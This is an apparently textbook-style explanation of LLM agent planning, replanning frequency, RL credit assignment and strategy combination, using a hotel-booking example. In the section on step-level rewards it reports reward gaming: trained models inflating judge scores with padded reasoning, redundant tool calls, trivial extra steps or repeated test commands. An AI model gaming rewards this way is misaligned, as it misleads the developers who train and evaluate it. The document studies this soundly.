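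The researchers varied how many steps of its plan an agent carried out before it reconsidered. The most cautious agent reconsidered after every step, the boldest only after finishing its plan, and others fell in between. They also varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed, and how long planning took. They measured each agent's effectiveness as the points it won divided by the points available.

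All the agents did worse as the world sped up, though by different amounts. Bold agents did better in a slowly changing world because their plans usually stayed valid, while cautious agents spent their time confirming that nothing had changed. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they abandoned holes that had vanished and went after new ones nearby, while bold agents kept walking towards holes that were gone. Longer planning times favoured boldness.

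Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that replanned early when certain events occurred, such as the hole they were heading for disappearing. These agents did better than bold agents that ignored such events. Watching for the few changes that would ruin a plan takes less computation than making a new plan after every step, and it catches many of the same problems.

### How often to replan: a worked example

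A small calculation shows why the speed of change matters. Suppose making a plan takes 5 units of effort, and each step on an outdated plan wastes 10. The agent replans every $k$ steps. At each step, the plan becomes outdated with probability $h$, and the agent doesn't notice until it next replans.

Planning then costs $5/k$ per step. In a stretch of $k$ steps, the plan breaks with probability of about $hk$. A break comes halfway through on average, so it spoils about $k/2$ steps at 10 units each. The expected waste is $hk \times (k/2) \times 10 = 5hk^2$ for the stretch, or $5hk$ per step. The total cost per step is

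$$C(k) \approx \frac{5}{k} + 5hk$$

This is lowest where the two terms are equal, at

$$k^{*} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{h}}$$

| Steps between plans ($k$) | Cost per step at $h = 0.01$ | Cost per step at $h = 0.04$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.05 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 1.25 | **2.00** |
| 10 | **1.00** | 2.50 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 4.25 |

With a 1% chance of a break per step ($h = 0.01$), the agent should replan every ten steps. With a 4% chance, it should replan every five, so when the world changes four times as fast, plans should be half as long. Replanning half or twice as often as it should raises the agent's overhead by only a quarter, so the interval doesn't have to be exact. But at $h = 0.01$, planning before every step creates five times as much overhead as replanning every ten.

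The formula holds only while $hk$ is small. At $h = 0.04$ and $k = 20$, $hk$ is 0.8 and the estimate is already too high. At $k = 100$ the second term alone gives 20 units per step, which is impossible when no step can waste more than 10.

The calculation also leaves out the fact that an agent notices many breaks without checking. For example, a hotel that has sold its room says so when the agent asks for it. If the agent notices every break at the next step, it can wait until then to replan and waste only one step. After the first plan, the combined penalty for wasted steps and replanning is about $h(10 + 5) = 15h$ per step, or 0.15 at $h = 0.01$, compared with 1.00 for the best fixed interval. But if a hotel's quote leaves out tax, nothing fails until the invoice arrives. For such problems the agent still needs to check at intervals, or at least before it pays.

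### Replanning only after a failure

Otani and colleagues compared full planning with step-by-step planning on about 3,000 questions whose answers were in databases or on Wikipedia. One question was whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. To answer it, an agent looks up Google's figure, finds Instagram's parent company, looks up that company's figure and compares the two. The agents that planned fully made a new plan only when a tool call failed, for example by returning nothing. Both designs used the same tools, examples and four models, and the researchers ran every question three times with each model.

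Full planning and step-by-step planning were within four percentage points of each other in accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, but step-by-step planning used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens. The difference was largest on the dataset with 27 tools, whose descriptions go into every call. There, GPT-5-mini answered 90.1% of questions correctly with full plans, using 21,144 input tokens per question, and 91.2% step by step, using 97,239. With full plans, GPT-5-mini wrote fewer output tokens and the other three models wrote more, but full planning still used fewer tokens overall because input made up most of the total.

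In one of the three exceptions, Qwen3-235B scored 9.8 points higher when it planned step by step than when it planned fully, on a set of questions that each combined up to five separate ones. In the other two, Gemini-3-Flash scored 15.4 and 17.2 points lower when it planned step by step, on two of the database sets. It often repeated a tool call with exactly the same input, even after that call had failed. On one of the two sets, it did this in 35.8% of questions when it planned step by step and in none when it planned fully. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out all the remaining steps pushes the model to change its approach instead of retrying the last action. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

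They also made the tools harder to use, so that a query had to use the database's exact terms or the search returned only one document. In most cases, the two designs lost about the same amount of accuracy, even though step-by-step agents should have had an advantage because they see every result before moving on. Both designs also did worse on questions that needed longer chains of tool calls or more parallel ones, and step-by-step planning gave no consistent benefit on these questions.

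These tasks suit full planning because the databases don't change during a run and an empty result is an obvious sign that something has gone wrong. A plausible but wrong answer from a tool would not trigger a new plan. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and expect that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploring an unfamiliar or unstable environment.

### Planning too often

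The world of Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, changes as monsters attack, night falls and the player gets hungry. Paglieri and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, without further training, play the game 100 times at each of several planning frequencies. The agent earned rewards for achievements such as making tools.

| Planning | Average reward | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
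| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used 69 times as much output as never planning, for almost the same reward. Planning at some steps but not others gave the best result. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second environment, where the agent has to find its way through a network but sees only the nearest part. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, which suggests that it kept changing its plan. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot.

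In Tileworld, planning too often was costly because the world moved on. That can't explain the result in Crafter, because the game pauses while the model writes. Paglieri and colleagues therefore divide the cost of planning into three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The middle term, the time that planning takes, is zero here. The last term is the harm from inconsistent plans. When a model plans imperfectly, each new plan may head in a different direction, and the agent abandons half-finished work. On this view, replanning can make an agent worse even if tokens are free. The researchers offer backtracking as evidence of this harm but did not measure the term directly. They note that frequent planning also makes the model's inputs longer, which may distract it.

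The best planning frequency differs between models and tasks. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B got steadily worse in Crafter the more often it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the network task with no plan or with a single plan at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need more. In Crafter, it did much worse when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the formatting marker for a plan with other markers from its training.

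Replanning at fixed intervals is crude, because how long a plan lasts depends on how accurate and detailed it is, as well as on how fast the world changes. "Get quotes from several venues" stays useful for days, while "click the third search result" may be wrong as soon as the page reloads. Ideally, an agent would replan exactly when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Paglieri and colleagues first tried telling models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan either always or never.

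Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned the 8B model on 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned at varied intervals, then trained it further with rewards from the game. The trained agent chose for itself when to plan. It reached a reward of 0.387 with 1,714 output tokens per game, slightly more than the untrained 70B model's best reward and with 85% fewer tokens. The same training without the plans reached 0.298. Planning helped only when the agent first learned from the example games. With rewards alone, the agent that could plan scored 0.210, below the 0.274 of one that could not.

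### Plans that rest on guesses

A plan can also be wrong from the start because the agent guessed at something it could not see. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, tested how far an agent should rely on such guesses. In their main task, the agent must fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms connect. "Aggressive" agents assumed a layout, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when they ran into a wall. "Conservative" agents planned only over connections they had seen. Some of the aggressive agents also received statistics about the buildings, for example that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86% of cases.

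Nearly all the agents that wrote their own plans found the coin. The table gives averages over three models, each of which attempted 100 buildings.

| Agent | Failed attempts | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.37 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.80 | 3.79 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.53 | 2.53 |
| Aggressive at first, then conservative, with statistics | 1.05 | 2.87 |

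Without statistics, committing to a guess saved about one call in eight but led to almost three failed attempts per building. With statistics, guessing saved more than two calls in five, though it still led to more failures than the conservative agent had. The result was similar in a household task where common sense could replace the statistics. When DeepSeek-Flash guessed where things were, it needed 3.81 calls instead of 5.69, but failed 2.83 times per task instead of 1.33.

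The comparison is incomplete because the conservative agents never received the statistics. Those agents might have used the statistics to choose which room to explore first, without assuming that any connection existed. The statistics were also accurate, which real background knowledge often isn't. This matters because the models tended to treat likely connections as facts. When Huang and colleagues had models write the problem in PDDL for a separate planning program to solve, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes reasserted a connection after seeing that it was missing.

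In the PDDL versions, the conservative agents failed more often than the aggressive ones on the household task. On the coin task, DeepSeek-Flash's conservative PDDL version failed mostly because it did not update the agent's own location, so the planning program worked out routes from the wrong room.

When an attempt fails in these tests, the agent only bumps into a wall. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend committing to guesses when background knowledge is reliable and mistakes are easy to recover from, and keeping to observed facts when mistakes are serious or permanent. The booking agent can guess which hotels are likely to have a room, since a wrong guess wastes one email.

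Web agents face the same problem, because they often plan before they have seen more than a site's first page. Aghzal and colleagues let agents whose plans had failed make one new plan, either continuing from the last successful subgoal or starting again. GPT-5-nano then completed substantially more subgoals and tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little. The new plans resembled the human plans less than the first plans had. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because agents that continued from the last successful subgoal had to list only the remaining ones. But it also suggests that a plan can suit what the agent has found on a site without resembling a person's plan.

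The size of the improvement is hard to interpret, because replanning also gave the agent a second attempt. A fair comparison would include agents that tried the same plan twice. A new plan also doesn't help if the agent can't carry it out. In one run on the Six Flags theme park website, the plan correctly included choosing a park from a menu. The agent opened the menu but failed each time it tried to select the park.

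### Comparison with the 1991 result

The recent tests support the view that neither constant replanning nor blind commitment is best in every setting. None of them varied how fast the world changes while keeping the rest of the task the same, so they don't test Kinny and Georgeff's central finding that faster change favours reconsidering plans more often. They also differ from Tileworld in what makes a plan stop working and in what the agent loses by replanning.

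| Test | What spoils a plan | Main cost of replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Kinny and Georgeff | Holes appear and vanish | Time, while the world changes |
| Otani and colleagues | Tool calls fail or return nothing | Tokens |
| Paglieri and colleagues | Dangers and needs arise during the game | Tokens and inconsistent behaviour |
| Huang and colleagues | Guesses about a fixed layout are wrong | Calls to the model |
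| Aghzal and colleagues | The website differs from what the model expected, or an action fails | Calls to the model and further actions |

The database results fit those from Tileworld when the world changed slowly, where bold agents won. They fit the results for bold agents that reacted to particular events even better, since a failed tool call is the same kind of event as a vanished hole. In Crafter, performance peaked when the agent planned every four steps. This is consistent with the idea of a best interval, but for a different reason, because no time passes in the game while the agent plans.

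The coin task results differ most from the 1991 pattern. The building never changes, so speed of change alone would favour boldness, but without statistics the bold agents saved few calls and failed far more often. This is consistent with Kinny and Georgeff's results, because their agents could see the whole grid. The coin task adds a second reason for caution, since an agent's plan may depend heavily on things it hasn't checked.

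Hotel rooms sell over hours or days, while the booking agent takes a step every few seconds, so availability rarely changes enough between steps to justify replanning. But the agent starts out knowing almost nothing about prices or available dates. It therefore does best to commit early to a general plan of collecting quotes, wait for the replies before choosing a hotel, and check again that the room is available before paying.

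## Choosing each action, and training a model to choose

A plan such as "collect quotes, then choose a hotel" doesn't settle what to do at each step. When the first quote arrives, the booking agent could accept it, ask whether it includes tax, or write to another hotel.

### The action with the highest expected value

In decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by how likely they are. In a run of many steps, this value has to include what the action makes possible later. If $h$ is the history so far, $r$ the immediate gain or cost of action $a$, and $h'$ the history after the next observation, the value of the action is

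$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \max_{a'} Q(h',a')\,\right]$$

The maximum means that the agent also takes the best action at every later step until the run ends. An email asking about tax can therefore be the best action even though its immediate value is slightly negative.

An agent can rarely calculate these values. For every email it could write, it would need to know how likely each reply is and work out the best response to it. But the formula gives a standard for judging an agent's choices.

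### How a language model picks an action

An LLM agent doesn't calculate expected values unless it does so in its written reasoning. It is likely to choose good actions only if training has made it favor them or its reasoning leads to them.

Most agents follow the ReAct pattern of reasoning before each action. The tool call $a_t$ therefore depends on the reasoning $z_t$ as well as on the history:

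$$\pi(z_t, a_t \mid h_t) = \pi(z_t \mid h_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

After receiving the hotel's quote, the model might write that the price is under the limit, but the email doesn't mention tax and the hotel gives no refunds. Once this text is in its input, the model is more likely to send an email than make a payment. But the reasoning can be wrong, and the tool call doesn't always follow from it.

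The harness can also sample several candidate actions, say five, have a second model score them, and run the one with the highest score. This can filter out some poor choices, but it takes more calls to the model and depends on the quality of the scores. If the scores are imprecise, the highest of the five is likely to be too high, so the harness may run an action because the second model overrated it.

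### When to check before acting

Suppose that a correct booking is worth 100, a wrong non-refundable booking costs 200, and the chance of an error is 0.1. Booking at once is worth

$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 200 = 70$$

A perfect check costs 5. If it finds an error, the agent doesn't book and loses nothing more, so checking first is worth

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 0 - 5 = 85$$

The information is worth 20 before subtracting the cost of the check, and 15 after. As with questions to the manager, the check is worthwhile when $pL > c$, which here means when the chance of an error is above 5/200, or 2.5%. If the hotel refunded most of the money and a mistake cost only 20, the check would save 2 on average, less than the 5 it costs, and the agent should book without checking. The rule assumes that the agent would otherwise book. If the chance of an error is above one in three, booking without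 checking has a negative expected value, and the alternative to checking is not booking at all.

Real checks are imperfect. If this one missed a fifth of errors, checking first would be worth 81. If it also wrongly flagged 10% of correct bookings, and the agent gave up on the room each time, the value would fall to 72, barely better than not checking.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, apply similar reasoning to a model that can either answer a question from memory or look it up first. Looking it up multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. If the model would be right with probability $p_{\text{direct}}$ from memory and $p_{\text{lookup}}$ after a search, it should search when

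$$\gamma\, p_{\text{lookup}} \ge p_{\text{direct}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{lookup}} = 0.8$, the model should answer from memory only if it is more than 72% likely to be right.

Such rules work only if the probabilities are roughly correct. In the booking example, an agent that put the chance of an error at 1% instead of 10% would expect the check to save only 2, and would skip it. Models often misjudge how likely they are to be right. On a set of questions about little-known facts, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ding and colleagues reduced it to 0.029 by adjusting the model's confidence to match its record on other questions. Models given the corrected estimates balanced cost and accuracy better than models trained only with reinforcement learning.

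### Agents that gather information first

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) records when agents gather information in a grid game. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 cells around it. It can spend energy to scan a wider area or reveal hidden cells. Some observations are wrong, some moves fail, and conditions change during the game. Five models each played 50 random games on each of three grid sizes.

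Four of the models did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, then mostly moved. The fifth, Qwen3-235B, spent many of its early steps triggering tiles with unknown effects, and won one game in 150. GPT-5 mini gathered the most information early. On the smallest grid it needed 23 steps in the games it won, compared with 31 to 43 for the other three successful models. But it won only 29% of its games overall, while those three won 38% to 41%.

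The study shows that these models tend to sense before acting, but it doesn't test whether sensing first helps. The models differ in many other ways, and nobody ran the same model with and without early scanning. The step counts also cover only games that the agent won, so a model that wins mainly easy games will look efficient. With 50 games per grid size, a success rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The instructions may also have encouraged caution, since they warned the models that observations could be misleading and that the world could change.

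### Why training on single answers is not enough

When a developer trains a model on single answers, the score covers each answer but not its effect on later steps. "Hotels usually have rooms free in March" may be a reasonable answer, but an agent that relies on it instead of emailing the hotel may fail. Single-answer training also gives a model little practice with situations that its own mistakes create, such as having asked three hotels about the wrong date.

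*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) gives an example of the gap. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, averaged 31.6% on six sets of maths problems. Its average fell to 20.2% when the researchers let it run code over several turns without further training. Reinforcement learning on single answers, without the tool, brought the average to 36.4%. Training on whole runs with the tool brought it to 39.9% with a standard method and 43.5% with the paper's own method.

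*R-Horizon* (2025) found a related weakness in maths without tools. Reasoning models already trained with reinforcement learning still did badly when a task combined several problems. When a model was trained on pairs of problems, rewarding it for both answers prepared it better for such tasks than rewarding it for only the last one.

Training a model to copy successful runs helps, but can still leave it failing most tasks. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips within a budget and other constraints. A model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 0.1% of test tasks at first, and on 19.7% after training on 1,198 successful runs by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then raised this to between 57.0% and 62.8%, depending on the reward. This second stage also gave the model more training on new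 tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the method itself.

### Learning from whole runs

In reinforcement learning on whole runs, the model attempts a task, a test scores the result, and the training program makes the actions from better runs more likely. Many agent developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage of run $i$, meaning how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

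$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_N)}$$

Suppose the agent attempts the booking four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get ±0.87, with the same signs.) The program then adjusts the model in proportion to

$$A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

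where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A positive advantage pushes the probability of every action in the run up, and a negative one pushes it down. The hotels' replies are part of the history, but the program doesn't train the model to produce them.

In the second run, the agent might find a suitable hotel, ask about tax, receive a correct price, and then enter 13 March on the booking form. All its actions get −1, although only the last was wrong. Similarly, a pointless email in a successful run gets +1. The credit assignment problem is working out how much each action contributed to the result.

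Comparing runs corrects some of this. If all four runs started with the same search, the marks for that search add up to zero. If asking about tax helps, it will appear in more successful runs than failed ones, given enough attempts. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that GRPO already implicitly assigns credit to individual steps in this way.

The averaging can take a lot of runs, though. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, distinguish critical steps, where the choice can change the outcome, from routine ones, where it can't. Whether the agent opens a hotel's page from a search result or from a saved link probably makes no difference. Under whole-run credit, routine steps contribute nothing on average, but they add random variation to every update. If $\rho$ is the share of steps that are critical, scoring each step separately improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor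 that grows as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

When $\rho$ falls from 1 to 1/16, this factor grows fourfold. Since averaging over $n$ runs reduces noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, whole-run training would need about sixteen times as many runs to compensate. The formula explained 99.9% of the variation in a small artificial environment that the researchers built to fit its assumptions. It gives an upper limit for real agents, because it assumes that each step's value is estimated perfectly and that some steps make no difference at all.

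Credit can also be wrong in a consistent direction. An agent whose tool call fails tends to try again, so failed runs often contain more calls. Suppose each successful run in the example has three tool calls and each failed run has six. The marks on tool calls then add up to

$$2 \times 3 \times (+1) + 2 \times 6 \times (-1) = -6$$

even though half the runs succeeded and some of the calls in the failed runs worked. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports a negative total of this kind in most batches of training data. As training continued, the model's accuracy rose, then fell below that of a model trained without the tool. It still called the tool about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. The negative total alone doesn't prove what caused the decline. However, cancelling it seems to help, because without this correction the average accuracy of a 1.5B model fell from 33.2%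 to 30.3%.

### Partial and staged rewards

If all four runs fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often when a long task is hard for the model. One remedy is to give partial credit. If the four failed trips satisfy 5, 6, 4 and 5 of a task's constraints, the advantages are 0, +1.4, −1.4 and 0, so the model can learn from the difference. But each run still has only one score, so partial credit doesn't identify which step was wrong.

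A staged reward gives partial credit at first and later counts only complete success. Wu and colleagues compared four rewards, using the same training tasks and settings for each model size. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test tasks.

| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for single constraints | 33.1% | 47.0% | **62.8%** |
| Credit only for whole groups of constraints | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
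| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Staged | **34.9%** | **49.9%** | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit most from staged rewards, but the evidence is weak. The staged reward led by only 1.1 points at 1.5B and 1.7 points at 3B, and the standard error of a difference between two rates here is about 2 points. The result at 7B, where the staged reward scored 5.8 points below partial credit, is more convincing.

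Partial credit has drawbacks too. Someone has to write the checks, which is easier for a trip with a fixed list of rules than for most office work. Partial credit can also make a model more specialised. On seven sets of factual questions, the 7B model scored 41.9% before reinforcement learning and 36.7% after training with partial credit. It scored 42.9% after training with credit for whole groups of constraints.

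### Credit for segments and turns

Giving each part of a run its own credit lets training reward good steps in failed runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes credit for a single turn from credit for a segment, which is a meaningful stretch of a run. In the booking task, all the emails needed to get one quote could form a segment. Assigning credit by segment requires fewer estimates than assigning it by turn, but a bad step still gets the same credit as the good steps in its segment.

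Turn-level methods estimate the value of each action separately. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes two such methods. One of them, GiGPO, compares actions from different runs that reached the same or a similar state. Suppose that in two runs the hotel has quoted £1,850 without mentioning tax. One agent asks about tax and succeeds, while the other pays and fails. GiGPO can then credit the question and penalise the payment without applying the same credit or penalty to the earlier steps. This adds little computation, but it works only if similar states recur.

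VinePPO instead continues the run several times from the same point and averages the results. Five continuations from each of 20 steps would add 100 partial runs to each original run. The environment must also be able to return to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulation but not after the agent has emailed a real hotel. A third option is to train a second model, called a critic, to predict the final score from each state. Pernot and Retault note that a critic doubles the size of the system in training, is hard to make accurate, and loses its advantage if its errors are too large.

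*When Credit Turns Against Tools* compares training methods on WebShop, the simulated online shop, using a 1.5B model. The model succeeded in 56.8% of tasks with whole-run credit, 65.0% with GiGPO, and 67.2% with the paper's own method. That method cancels the negative total on tool calls, compares runs that use tools with runs that don't, and trains the model again on calls from earlier successful runs. The gain over whole-run credit is large, but it was measured on only one small model, in a shop where the same pages probably come up often, which suits GiGPO.

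### Rewards for single steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step as the agent takes it. The best-known evidence comes from maths, where Lightman and colleagues found that scoring each step of a solution worked much better than scoring only the answer. According to Chen and colleagues, the step scoring took 800,000 human labels, far more than developers can afford for every kind of agent task. Most developers therefore use an AI judge instead.

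Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested such a judge on agents that edit film trailers. They trained a 9B model on 716 tasks and tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from other films. For step $t$ of run $i$, they added the judge's score to the usual advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ either stayed at 0.5 throughout, or stayed at 0.5 for the first 20 of 50 updates and then fell to zero over the next ten.

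The untrained model scored 0.284 overall on a 0-to-1 scale. Training on the outcome alone raised this to 0.413, and adding step-level rewards that faded out during training raised it to 0.447. When the step-level rewards kept a fixed weight, the model did worse than with outcome rewards alone on three of the four kinds of task. The judge's scores kept rising while task completion and outcome scores fell, because the model had learned to reason at unnecessary length and make redundant tool calls.

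Most of the benefit came on Fine Cut tasks, which cover sound and transitions and took more than 60 turns on average. On these tasks, the model scored 0.293 when trained with fading rewards and 0.201 with outcome rewards. On the shorter tasks, the gain was at most about 10%. Step-level rewards may therefore matter more in longer runs, but Fine Cut was also the only kind of task whose final score came entirely from AI judges. The method also requires a lot of judging, since Zhao and colleagues averaged three judgements for each turn, or 180 for a 60-turn run.

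More detailed feedback was not always better. The researchers also trained the model to match, word by word, a copy of itself that was given extra information. When the copy was given reference answers, the trained model's overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When the copy was given suggestions for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.

Step-level rewards mislead when an agent can raise them without making progress. If the reward is the average step score, a solution with three good steps out of four scores 0.75, but adding twelve trivial correct steps raises the score to 0.94. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this pattern in a method that took 40% of its reward from the average step score. Both the reward and the number of steps rose during training. Under another reward, which had no penalty related to the number of steps, the model began to write each solution as a single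 step.

Judges can also mistake activity for progress. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a reward for repeated attempts to fix a problem, which an agent can earn by running the same test command again and again. To prevent this, the paper uses fixed checks that subtract a point for repeated or empty commands. The checks never add points, so the agent can't earn any from them, but they catch only the tricks that developers have thought of.

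*TIER* (2026) describes a method that replaces the judge with evidence from the tools. The reward depends on whether each call has the right format, fits the tool's description and runs, and on whether the final answer is correct. Any valid route earns credit, whereas a reward based on a reference run penalises an agent for taking a different one. On tasks of one to six steps, agents trained this way stayed above 90% accuracy, while the accuracy of agents trained on reference runs collapsed after the fourth step. The checks on each call take little compute, but a call can pass them all and still be a mistake. If an agent requests a booking for 13 March and that is the wrong date, only the check on the final answer would catch it.

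## Combining several strategies toward one goal

The booking agent can look for a room in at least three ways. It can check its own organisation's meeting rooms, search booking websites, or write to venues directly. Each of these is a strategy, a general way of reaching the goal. Each strategy has its own plan, which the agent can revise without giving up the strategy. An agent with several strategies is more likely to find a room, because one may work where another fails. But it has to decide which to try first, how long to persist with each, and how to keep them from interfering with each other.

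### What makes several strategies one pursuit

Three searches for a room serve the same goal only if the agent judges their results by the same test, which here is the outcome test in the manager's specification. If the agent settles for a room that seats only 30 because it is the largest in its own building, it has changed the goal to suit the strategy.

The strategies also need a shared budget, since an agent that allows each of them £2,000 could commit £6,000. No strategy should undo another's work. Suppose the agent has a provisional hold on a hotel room and releases it because a website lists a cheaper one. If the website is out of date, the agent ends up with neither room.

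Finally, to combine the three strategies, the agent should use what it learns from one attempt to guide the next. For example, if the booking sites show that a trade fair has filled every hotel in town, the agent should write to venues in a nearby town.

A single-turn system can also make several attempts. In a method known as self-consistency, a model answers the same question many times and a program picks the most common answer. If each of $n$ answers is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

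$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each of three independent answers has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 66%. But something still has to pick out the right answer, and answers from one model are rarely independent. Ten answers about which hotel has a room free on 12 March all lack the same information, which only the hotels can supply. If the model's most common answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes that answer more likely to win a vote among them.

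In *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an AI system learned from its attempts instead. GPT-6 wrote reasoning strategies as short programs, which three small Qwen3 models used to answer questions. In each round, GPT-6 looked up related programs in a shared library, wrote five candidates and tested them on sample questions. It then added the candidates to the library with their accuracy, their cost and notes on when they worked. New programs could build on old ones by calling them.

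The researchers compared the results with 18 standard methods, including voting, on 30 sets of questions. Average accuracy was 74.7%, against 74.0% for the strongest standard method, and answering cost 39% less. That cost covers the small models but not GPT-6, so the saving matters most when the system reuses a finished strategy for many questions. The library also helped on ten new sets of questions, where the system tested five stored strategies and used one of them without designing anything new. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.4%, although on one set the chosen strategy cost about 32 times as much as the standard method. GPT-6 could easily test its strategies because these questions have known answers. The booking agent can't test its strategies this way because it has no practice hotels to write to.

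### Four ways to combine them

The simplest arrangement is fallback, in which the agent tries one strategy and moves to the next if that fails. This suits tasks where attempts are quick, failures are easy to recognise and the result isn't urgent. It saves effort because the later strategies often never run. But a strategy that neither succeeds nor fails, such as contacting a hotel that never answers, can block the sequence, so each strategy needs a deadline.

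Trying several strategies in parallel suits urgent tasks, provided the agent can cancel the attempts it doesn't need. Every attempt uses resources, and two may succeed at once. To avoid a double booking, for example, an agent reserving a room should use each strategy only to find rooms and request holds, then pay in a single final step.

Sometimes a quick observation shows which strategy fits. For example, if the meeting is tomorrow, the agent has no time to wait for emails and should go straight to websites that confirm immediately. Choosing this way takes the least effort when the observation is reliable, because otherwise the agent still needs a fallback.

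A main agent can also divide the work among sub-agents, which each take a part and report back. One might cover hotels, another universities and a third community halls. Each sub-agent has its own context window, so the venues' emails don't crowd the main agent's input. This suits large tasks whose parts barely affect each other. It works less well when each sub-agent's discoveries change what the others should do, because the others only learn of them if an agent passes them on. Sub-agents also need good briefing, which was missing in some of the failed team runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

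An agent can mix these arrangements. Venues take a day to reply, so it could send the emails first and search the websites while it waits.

### Which strategy to try first

Suppose the three strategies have the following chances and costs, where one unit of cost is ten tool calls.

| Strategy | Chance of success | Cost | Chance divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rooms | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Booking sites | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
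| Writing to venues | 0.8 | 8 | 0.10 |

If the strategies fail independently, all three fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.07$, so the agent finds a room 93% of the time. The order makes no difference to this figure, but it does affect the cost. If the agent works down the table, it always pays for the first strategy, pays for the second only if the first fails, and pays for the third only if both have failed. The expected cost is

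$$1 + 0.7 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 8 = 5.2$$

In the reverse order, it is

$$8 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 8.5$$

Starting with the strategy most likely to work is therefore the more expensive choice here. To see why the ratio of chance to cost gives the best order, compare two neighbouring strategies, $i$ and $j$. Trying $i$ first costs $c_i + (1-p_i)c_j$ on average, and trying $j$ first costs $c_j + (1-p_j)c_i$. The first sum is smaller when

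$$\frac{p_i}{c_i} > \frac{p_j}{c_j}$$

Any order that breaks this rule can be made cheaper by swapping two neighbours.

Running all three strategies in parallel uses 11 units and succeeds just as often. The extra 5.8 units are justified only if the time saved is worth more than 58 tool calls.

Under this rule, any room that passes the test is as good as any other. An agent that stops at a £1,950 room from a booking site will never learn that a university would have charged £1,400. If the manager would prefer a cheaper room even within the limit, the manager should say so in the goal, and the agent should compare several offers before it books.

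### When strategies fail for the same reason

The 93% depends on independent failures. If a trade fair has taken every room in the area, all three strategies fail together. Let $q$ be the chance that no suitable room exists, and suppose that each strategy's overall chance of success stays the same and that failures are otherwise independent. When a room does exist, strategy $i$ then finds one with probability $p_i/(1-q)$, and the chance that at least one strategy succeeds is

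$$(1-q)\left[1 - \prod_i \left(1 - \frac{p_i}{1-q}\right)\right]$$

| Chance that no room exists | At least one strategy succeeds | Writing to venues works after the other two fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 48% |

In the last row, the three strategies together are no more likely to find a room than writing to venues alone, because in this example emailing them finds a room whenever there is one. Trying the cheap strategies first still lowers the expected cost from 8 to 5.5.

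The last column shows how evidence from one strategy should affect the next. When $q$ is 0.2, the failure of the first two strategies raises the chance that no room exists from 20% to 52%. An agent that still expects the emails to work 80% of the time has ignored those failures. Before making 80 tool calls for the emails, the agent could ask the manager whether the meeting can move to another date or town, since a different date might help all three strategies.

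For the same reason, a new strategy helps most when it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. For example, an agent looking for a hotel gains little by searching three booking websites instead of one if they all list the same hotels.

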